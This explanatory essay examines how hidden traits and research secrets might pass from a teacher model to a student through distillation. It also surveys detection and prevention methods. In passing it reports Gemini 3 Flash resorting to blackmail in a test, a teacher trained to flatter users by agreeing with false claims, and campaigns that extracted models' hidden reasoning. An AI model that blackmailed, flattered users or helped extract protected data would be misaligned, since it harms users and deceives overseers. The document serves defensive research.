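A student that can't reproduce a secret may still reveal whether the secret was in its teacher's training data. A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on an example the attacker already has. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked students this way to learn about their teachers' data. The attacker trains many other teachers and students, half with the example in the teacher's data and half without, and checks which group the target student resembles.

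For many examples, the attack worked nearly as well on the student as on the teacher, although it did worse on average. The information had reached the student through the teacher's predictions about other things. In one case, the researchers used predictions on ten other images to tell whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The rest mostly showed reddish things that the teacher was slightly more likely to label as birds after training on the parrot.

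This looks a lot like subliminal learning, and it happened in image classifiers years before anyone used that name. But the attacker learned only one bit about an example it already had. The PIN attack also depends on comparing known candidates. Both attacks confirm that traces of a secret survive in unrelated outputs, and that someone with the right tools and a short list of candidates can detect them. Neither produced a student that could state the secret when asked. Some secrets also leak more than others. Jagielski and colleagues found that a secret example was easier to detect when the student's training data contained near-duplicates of it, and that the examples most exposed in the teacher tended to be the most exposed in the student.

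### Suppressed knowledge and fresh weights

A developer may train a model to stop showing some knowledge before anyone distils it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote, Cloud and colleagues (2025) asked whether the hidden knowledge still reaches the student. They pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard methods. This suppression is shallow, so a little training on Korean text quickly restores the ability.

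The researchers next trained a student with random initial weights to imitate the suppressed model. The student learned English, but apparently inherited very little of the suppressed Korean. When they then trained it on Korean text, it learned the language much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never encountered Korean. They got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

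Another student started from the original bilingual weights and learned to imitate a model that had never seen Korean. It matched that model's outputs almost perfectly, yet relearned Korean quickly. Starting weights can therefore hold knowledge that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. Between these extremes, some students started from a partly randomised copy of the suppressed model. The more noise the copy contained, the more slowly the student relearned Korean.

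*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by the paper's lead author, connects this to subliminal learning and says that hidden traits do not pass to a student unless it shares the teacher's initialization. That claim is too strong, since Tang and colleagues have since shown that preferences sometimes pass without a shared initialization, but new weights do seem to be a considerable barrier to transfer.

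A laboratory would worry about a teacher and student that share a base model without the secret, where the teacher learns it afterwards. Neither student matches this situation. In the Korean experiment, the student with shared weights had the knowledge from the start, so it didn't need to learn it from the teacher's outputs. Suppression had also removed most signs of Korean from those outputs, whereas a laboratory's model might have no such suppression. The experiment is therefore good evidence about unrelated students but provides little evidence about related ones.

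### Three invented research secrets

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on its internal research, and the model learns three secrets: the next big training run should use a learning rate of 0.000237, a new training method works better than the usual one, and the laboratory's researchers now favour models with external memory over simply building larger models. Someone then trains a copy of the same base model on number lists the first model generated, or on its answers to everyday questions.

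The learning rate is the secret least likely to be transmitted, although it is the shortest. A value with three significant digits and a plausible size is one of perhaps 2,700 possibilities, or 8 nats, so even at 0.00001 nats per token the bound would allow it to be transmitted in 800,000 tokens. However, the student would probably struggle to learn it. Roger's short passwords were transmitted poorly when the prompt presented them as passwords, and Borkar and colleagues found that students rarely inherit difficult text even when they train on it. The student might instead pick up a vague preference for suggesting smaller learning rates than most people use. The exact figure would be more at risk if the laboratory released full next-token probabilities on related questions, such as other settings for the same run. That would resemble the experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová, but a sensible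 filter would remove such questions.

If the figure were in a system prompt instead, and the underlying model were public, an attacker who knew the rest of the prompt could test the 2,700 candidates directly, as with the PINs, without a student. It is unknown whether this works as well for settings and ordinary prose as it does for PINs and number lists.

Whether the training method is transmitted may depend on how new it is. If it combines familiar ideas, such as saving the hardest examples for last and averaging several late checkpoints, the base model already knows the parts, and the student has to learn only that they belong together and are worth proposing. This is similar to letter counting, which the student could already partly do and which improved through sampled text alone. The student might then start to write training code in that style without being able to say why it works.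 A method that relies on an unfamiliar calculation is more like the random function, which students learned only roughly and only from soft labels, and a rough version of an algorithm may not run at all.

The preference for external memory is the secret most likely to be transmitted. It is the same kind of trait as the love of owls that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) passed on through sampled numbers in *Subliminal Learning*, and the base model already knows the alternatives. It would also affect many of the teacher's answers, which was the deciding factor in Roger's follow-ups. The teacher would need to hold the preference strongly, and the student would normally need the same base model. Even then, transmission might fail for no obvious reason, as it did for the preference for dolphins.

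The student might also acquire a related idea rather than the secret itself. A student whose teacher preferred vermilion ended up preferring red, so this one might favour retrieval from documents or some other way of extending a model's memory. That would still be useful to a competitor, because knowing which direction a laboratory has chosen can be valuable even without the details. But the competitor would have to think to ask about it, and would need a control student to distinguish the laboratory's preference from one the base model already had.

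## Routes in practice, detection and prevention

A model trained on a laboratory's secrets can affect a second model only if someone trains the second on the first model's outputs. The laboratory might do this itself when it builds a sibling or successor of the first model, or an open model from the same base. A competitor might do it with text collected through the laboratory's API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model.

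### Four routes to another model

Laboratories publish little about which of their models train on which others, so parts of this table are educated guesses.

| New model | Same base model? | Available outputs | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling inside the laboratory | Often | Text and full probabilities | As much as the laboratory cares to generate |
| Successor | Only if the laboratory reuses the base | Text and full probabilities | Potentially very large |
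| Open model from the same base | Yes | Both for the laboratory, usually only text for outsiders | Large for the laboratory, limited by access for outsiders |
| Outsider's own model | Almost never | Usually only text | Millions of exchanges |

A sibling meets all the conditions for hidden transfer, but not every related model is a sibling in this sense. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A smaller model can't start from the larger one's weights, so it isn't a sibling. The risk is greater when a laboratory fine-tunes one base model into several products and uses one of them to write training data for the others.

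A successor model that was pretrained separately should pick up much less from its predecessor, because traits pass poorly between different base models. But a model with a new name may not have been pretrained separately, as seems to be the case with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

If a laboratory trains an open model on a private model's outputs, anyone can study the released weights indefinitely, and nobody can withdraw them. An outsider can also use the open model as a student with the right base and train it on text from the private model. This puts the outsider in much the same position as Cloud and colleagues with their two copies of GPT-4.1 nano.

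A leak can also take two steps. Suppose an internal research model passes its preference for external memory to the laboratory's public chat model through number lists. The chat model then recommends external memory in ordinary answers, and a competitor's model with an unrelated base can pick up the preference by training on those answers. Only the first step requires the two models to share a base.

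### Distillation by outsiders

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training data for a reasoning model.

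The numbers have since grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), relaying a September disclosure, describes a single campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, that is 151 billion tokens. Even at 0.00001 nats per token, the low rate assumed earlier for a faint secret, that text could hold 1.5 million nats. The obstacle for these outsiders is therefore their different base model, not a lack of information.

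*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That would seriously hinder anyone copying Claude's coding ability. It does less against hidden transfer, since 1% of 151 million exchanges is about 150 times the 10,000 lists that passed on a love of cats.

Outsiders also have other sources of model outputs. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers allegations that both companies trained on an OpenAI model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct collection.

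None of these companies claims to have found a rival's research secrets in such text. A laboratory can also keep models trained on internal research off its public API, so outsiders see only what has already reached the public models.

### Secrets stated or applied in the text

A secret leaks much more easily through outputs that contain it than through hidden transfer. If the secret is the invented learning rate of 0.000237, the model may include it when a customer asks for a settings file for a large training run. The customer can then read the number without training anything. A competitor's model can learn it from a few such files, even if it was built from a different base model.

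Secrets are harder to spot when a model uses them without naming them. A model that has learned an unpublished training method may use it in a customer's code, and a filter that looks for the method's internal name would let the code through. But the method is still in the code, so an expert could work it out, and a student model could imitate it regardless of which base model it was built on.

Written reasoning is especially risky because it may include details that the model leaves out of its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their normally hidden reasoning, which OpenAI says can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

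*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November, explains why the company guards the exact wording of its models' reasoning. According to O'Shei's summary of the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), students trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. One safeguard scans what the model sends to outside tools, and another drops the hidden reasoning from a conversation if someone edits an earlier message.

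O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The objection is fair, and the trade-off is worse for a laboratory that also worries about its secrets, because reasoning that shows customers what the model is doing could reveal those secrets to a competitor.

### Inherited quirks in Gemini

The best evidence from production models concerns odd habits in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and it expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on written answers, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

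The team looked for the source of the three habits in a follow-up from June 2026, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They fine-tuned the pretrained base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and changed only which model had written the answers.

The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original training answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Students trained on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also moved roughly in line with their teachers. The negative emotion depended much less on which model was the teacher.

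The researchers then tried to remove the habits. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two competing answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the date confusion, but deleting the prompts from the dataset hardly changed it. The two methods had the same effects on blackmail when applied to 540 prompts that led to role-play.

This difference between replacing and deleting answers matters for anyone who relies on filters. A replacement gives the student an example of different behavior, but after a deletion the student apparently behaves as the remaining Gemini answers suggest.

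Google DeepMind counts the result as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations. Tang and colleagues weaken that argument with their finding that preferences sometimes pass between such models. The conclusion is still probably right, because the answers were ordinary prose on many subjects and could easily have contained mild versions of each habit that a filter would miss. The students also blackmailed more often than their teachers, which wouldn't be expected if they had simply copied a hidden trait.

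Whichever mechanism is at work, a laboratory with secrets faces much the same risk that a student model might learn its teacher's research habits even after every conversation about training runs is deleted. But the trait in the experiments, doubting the date, is a disposition. The experiments did not test whether a stored fact would also survive the deletion of every example that mentions it.

### Mixing teachers

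A laboratory might try to dilute a trait by combining outputs from several models. Google DeepMind tested this by randomly choosing either Gemini's or Olmo's answer to each prompt. The date confusion fell steadily as the share of Gemini answers fell, but blackmail was more persistent and required fewer Gemini answers. Blackmail increased even when the dataset used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, where one of the models had refused a request, and Olmo's for the rest.

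Mixing therefore weakens some traits and leaves others largely intact, and nobody would know in advance which. Clarke and colleagues found that diluting poisoned data with similar harmless examples can even backfire when the behaviour has a trigger. With a stored fact, the outcome would probably depend on how the text conveys it. If 1% of the text states the learning rate outright, someone who searches for it can still find it. If the only trace is a slight bias in number lists, dilution should weaken that signal further.

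### Clearing text by content or by author

A provenance rule classifies a text by which model wrote it, what that model had trained on and what was in its prompt. If a model with access to a laboratory's secrets writes a list of random-looking numbers, a content filter, which checks only the text itself, passes the list. A provenance rule treats the list as confidential because of the model that wrote it.

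Gisler, He and Qiu tested the limits of content filtering in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026). They wanted text whose meaning the teacher could not choose, so they had the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They prompted it to love a certain animal but strictly instructed it to preserve the meaning of each sentence. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words related to the animal.

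Students trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases still picked up some preferences. Compared with students of a neutral paraphraser, they named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were between two and three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal. A dolphin-loving teacher, for example, paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, almost as much as before. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect. A reader who judged this dataset by its content would expect it to reduce a model's preference for dolphins, if it had any effect.

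A few softened insults got through the filter, but a check with another model found them in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. They tested only traits involving animals, and they used one model as both teacher and student, so the results apply most directly to teachers and students that share a base model.

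Paraphrasing the teacher's text with a model that lacks the trait can also serve as a defence. This should remove signals in the choice of words, because the new words come from the second model. It can't remove signals in the meaning, such as a secret that the text states, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the learning rate. Draganov and colleagues' answers that favoured public transport would also keep most of their hints. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* cites work in which paraphrasing was not a reliable defence.

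Provenance rules also have gaps. A model with no secrets in its weights may write about a confidential document in its prompt, so the record has to include the prompt. Students of a restricted model would also have to be restricted, as would their own students, until a laboratory had few models it could use freely. Someone would eventually have to decide when a model is clean enough to use freely, and that requires a test of the model or its data.

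### Turning the hidden trait into a sentence

One way to test a dataset is to search for the system prompt that best explains it. If a prompted teacher wrote the data, no other system prompt makes the data more probable on average than the teacher's own, because KL divergence is never negative. Finding that prompt is hard because the number of possible prompts is enormous.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a search method called SALVE, which doesn't change the model's weights. It begins with a soft prompt, a list of 128 adjustable vectors that replace the words of a system prompt. Gradient descent changes these vectors to make the suspicious data more probable. The resulting vectors aren't readable, so the researchers then ask the model to write out its system prompt.

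The model often gives a generic reply, such as saying it is a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts, scores each new draft by how probable it makes 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

The researchers ran the method five times on number lists from each of four Qwen teachers, which had been prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls respectively. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. Seven other methods that searched for text directly never recovered a prompt that named it. Qwen named the animal in 88% of answers when given the recovered prompts as system prompts, compared with 98% for the original prompts. The soft prompt contributed more than the elaborate search, since sampling many descriptions and keeping the best also named the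 animal in 18 runs.

SALVE requires the dataset and the model that generated it, or a closely related model. Investigators don't need to suspect a particular trait, so the method is suitable for checking data before anyone trains on it. SALVE also detected traits in preference data that researchers had selected using a different model.

SALVE has been tested on preferences and on broad behaviours such as flattery, but not on stored facts. In principle, the argument about the best system prompt also applies to a prompt that contains a password. But a prompt with only the last digit wrong would make the data almost as probable as the correct prompt would, so the search would have very little to guide it. If the teacher learned a secret through training, there may be no prompt that reproduces its effects.

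The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* ranks words by the student's LoRA weights. This identified the trait of nearly every student without using the number lists. A preference for external memory might show up in the ranking as words like "memory" or "retrieval". An exact learning rate probably wouldn't show up, because its digits are common tokens with many other uses.

### Finding a trait without naming it

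*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method that looks for whatever stays the same when a teacher model writes about different things. A teacher's preference for owls should affect a student similarly whether the teacher wrote number lists or news summaries, while the skills the student learns should vary with the task.

The laboratory first has one teacher write $m$ datasets for different tasks. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each and records the change in the weights, $\Delta_j$. It then computes the average change $\bar\Delta$ and the matrix $S$ of how the changes vary:

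$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top, \qquad \hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The direction $\hat u$ is the estimate of the trait. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the changes vary between datasets. For example, three students might move 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 units along the trait direction and 1, 5 and 9 units along a perpendicular direction for some skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill, but the variance is 0.005 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.47 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

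To remove the trait from a student with weight change $\Delta$, the laboratory subtracts part of the change along $\hat u$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten kinds of data, including code, lists of minerals and step-by-step answers to maths problems. For each student, they estimated $\hat u$ from the other nine datasets. In the tests they report, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the animal preference while the student stayed about as good at its task.

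Much larger values of $\alpha$ help to identify the trait. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At higher values it wrote nonsense. The mentions are a little odd, because any value above 1 pushes the student past zero to the opposite side, where one might expect it to dislike the animal. The direction may represent the animal itself more than love of it.

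SALVE and the weight lens can detect a trait without prior knowledge of it, so if detection counts as a defence, Egan and colleagues go too far in saying that all existing defences require such knowledge. STIFLE also removes what it finds, but it needs several varied datasets from one teacher, access to the weights and a fine-tuning run for each dataset. A laboratory can meet these requirements for a sibling model, but someone who has bought a single dataset can't. STIFLE also always returns some direction, so a person still has to work out whether that direction represents a trait.

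The experiments covered only animal preferences, each from a single system prompt. STIFLE also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait, and research secrets would break that assumption. Knowledge of a better training method, for example, would help with code but not with lists of minerals, so STIFLE would probably treat it as a skill and leave it in place. The researchers also argue that a trait which passes through only some datasets is mostly harmless because the student won't show it reliably, but one dataset is enough to leak a secret.

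### Limiting a known trait during training

A laboratory that knows which trait it wants to block can act earlier, during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proposes corridor regularization, which lets a student model train normally as long as it doesn't drift too far along a chosen trait direction.

The researchers first write prompts that call for the trait and neutral prompts, and measure how they change the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. This gives a formula for estimating the student's drift, $\hat\delta$, from its own probabilities for the same answers. They then add a penalty to the usual training loss:

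$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\Big[\max(0,\hat\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\tau_{\text{low}}-\hat\delta)^2\Big]$$

The corridor runs from $\tau_{\text{low}}$ to $\tau_{\text{high}}$. The penalty is zero inside the corridor and grows with the square of the distance outside it, scaled by the constant $\lambda$.

In Qwen, the method cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. The second figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a single student could do noticeably better or worse. These are the average results for animals:

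| Animal | Before training | Ordinary training | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |

The students' accuracy on the number lists fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. In the Llama animal experiments, it fell by about 4 points. There was little benefit except with owls, because the other preferences had barely passed to the students in the first place. The researchers also tried a more general penalty for moving away from the base model. It lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it suppressed malicious responses in Qwen equally well.

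Having to specify the trait is a serious weakness when the trait is misalignment that nobody has noticed. It is less of a problem for secrets, because a laboratory knows what its secrets are. It could include the phrase "external memory" among the fixed answers and check that the student doesn't become more likely to give it. However, the list of secrets might be long, and keeping it in the training system would let a thief find them all in one place. The researchers didn't test the method on stored facts, and they warn that a student trained for longer might acquire a trait in a way that the fixed measurement doesn't cover.

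### Limits of auditing

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Tamas Madl asks whether a laboratory could predict a transfer before it trains the student. The natural test, based on the calculation for the first training step, is to compute the student's first update and measure its cosine with the change in the teacher's weights. In the small digit classifier, this cosine separated successful from failed transfers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

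The test was less reliable on language models. For single-word preferences, it scored 0.94 on Pythia-1B but 0.49 on a Qwen model, no better than chance. Even in Pythia, the cosine did not measure the cause of the transfer, which occurred without a shared initialization. Madl found no reliable test of this kind for any trait that language models passed on through their ordinary outputs.

Checks after training worked well for single words. A scan that compares the student with its base model and lists words that have become unusually likely scored above 0.99, and it caught cases that a filter on the training data would miss. When Madl deleted a company's name from the teacher's probabilities, the student's probability for that name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because related words still conveyed the preference. Editing the name's row in the output layer could then stop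 the leak. The scan might detect a project's code name but probably not a string of ordinary digits.

Conditional behaviour was much harder to detect. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities after Madl had deleted words of agreement and correction. Madl measured the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase with true ones, to exclude a general habit of saying yes. By this measure the student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits failed to detect it in either of two model families.

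The training prompts still contained factual claims, so this wasn't transfer through unrelated data. But this case is more relevant to research secrets than a general fondness for a word is, because a secret that comes out only in reply to the right question is also conditional. A clean result from the word scan would not be evidence that such conditional behaviour is absent. Madl concludes that the best protection against it is control over the training process and the teachers in it, which is again a question of provenance.

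### Using a different base or withholding probabilities

Developers can reduce the transfer of hidden traits by starting the student from a different base model from the teacher's. This requires no knowledge of the trait and no special software. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, a Qwen student of a malicious Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after training on the lists that best matched the trait. The rate never exceeded 0.9% in the six pairs where the teacher and student were different models.

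The closest evidence on stored facts comes from Borkar and colleagues, whose student model inherited very little of what its teacher had memorised. However, they had no student with the same base model as the teacher for comparison. As the Gemini quirks show, using a different base model gives little protection against habits that are visible in the text.

Withholding next-token probabilities has the most direct evidence of any measure for keeping memorised data from passing to another model. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, student models needed soft labels, which are the teacher's output probabilities, to recover random labels they had never seen. Withholding probabilities wouldn't have stopped the transfer of preferences or letter counting, which passed through sampled text.

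An outsider can also estimate a probability by sending the same request many times. If the true value is 0.3, the typical error after $n$ samples is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/n}$, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 210,000 requests for one token in one context. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes fine details very hard to recover, although a few valuable probabilities might still be worth the effort.

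### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures that comes with a mathematical guarantee for stored facts. It requires that a training procedure $M$ behave almost identically whether or not any single document is in the training data. For every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document, and every set $A$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta$$

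A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. In practice, engineers limit how much each document can influence a training step and then add random noise to the update.

The guarantee also covers anything computed from the trained model without using the documents again, so nobody has to predict which signal might carry the secret. It applies to the model's text, its full output probabilities, and every student trained on either, whatever the student's base model.

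Suppose the learning rate appears in one document and is equally likely to be any of 2,700 values. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, someone with access to the teacher or its students has at most an $e/2700$ chance of guessing the value, or about 0.1%, compared with about 0.04% for a blind guess.

But a laboratory's important findings usually appear in more than one document. If eight documents mention the learning rate, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{8}$, or about 2,981. The bound on the chance of a correct guess is then greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Treating all the documents about a project as one unit would restore the protection, but then the model could learn hardly anything specific about the project, and the laboratory would have little reason to train on those documents.

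Applying differential privacy only to the student doesn't solve the problem either. It would hide the influence of any single number list, but the teacher's preference for owls affects all 10,000 lists.
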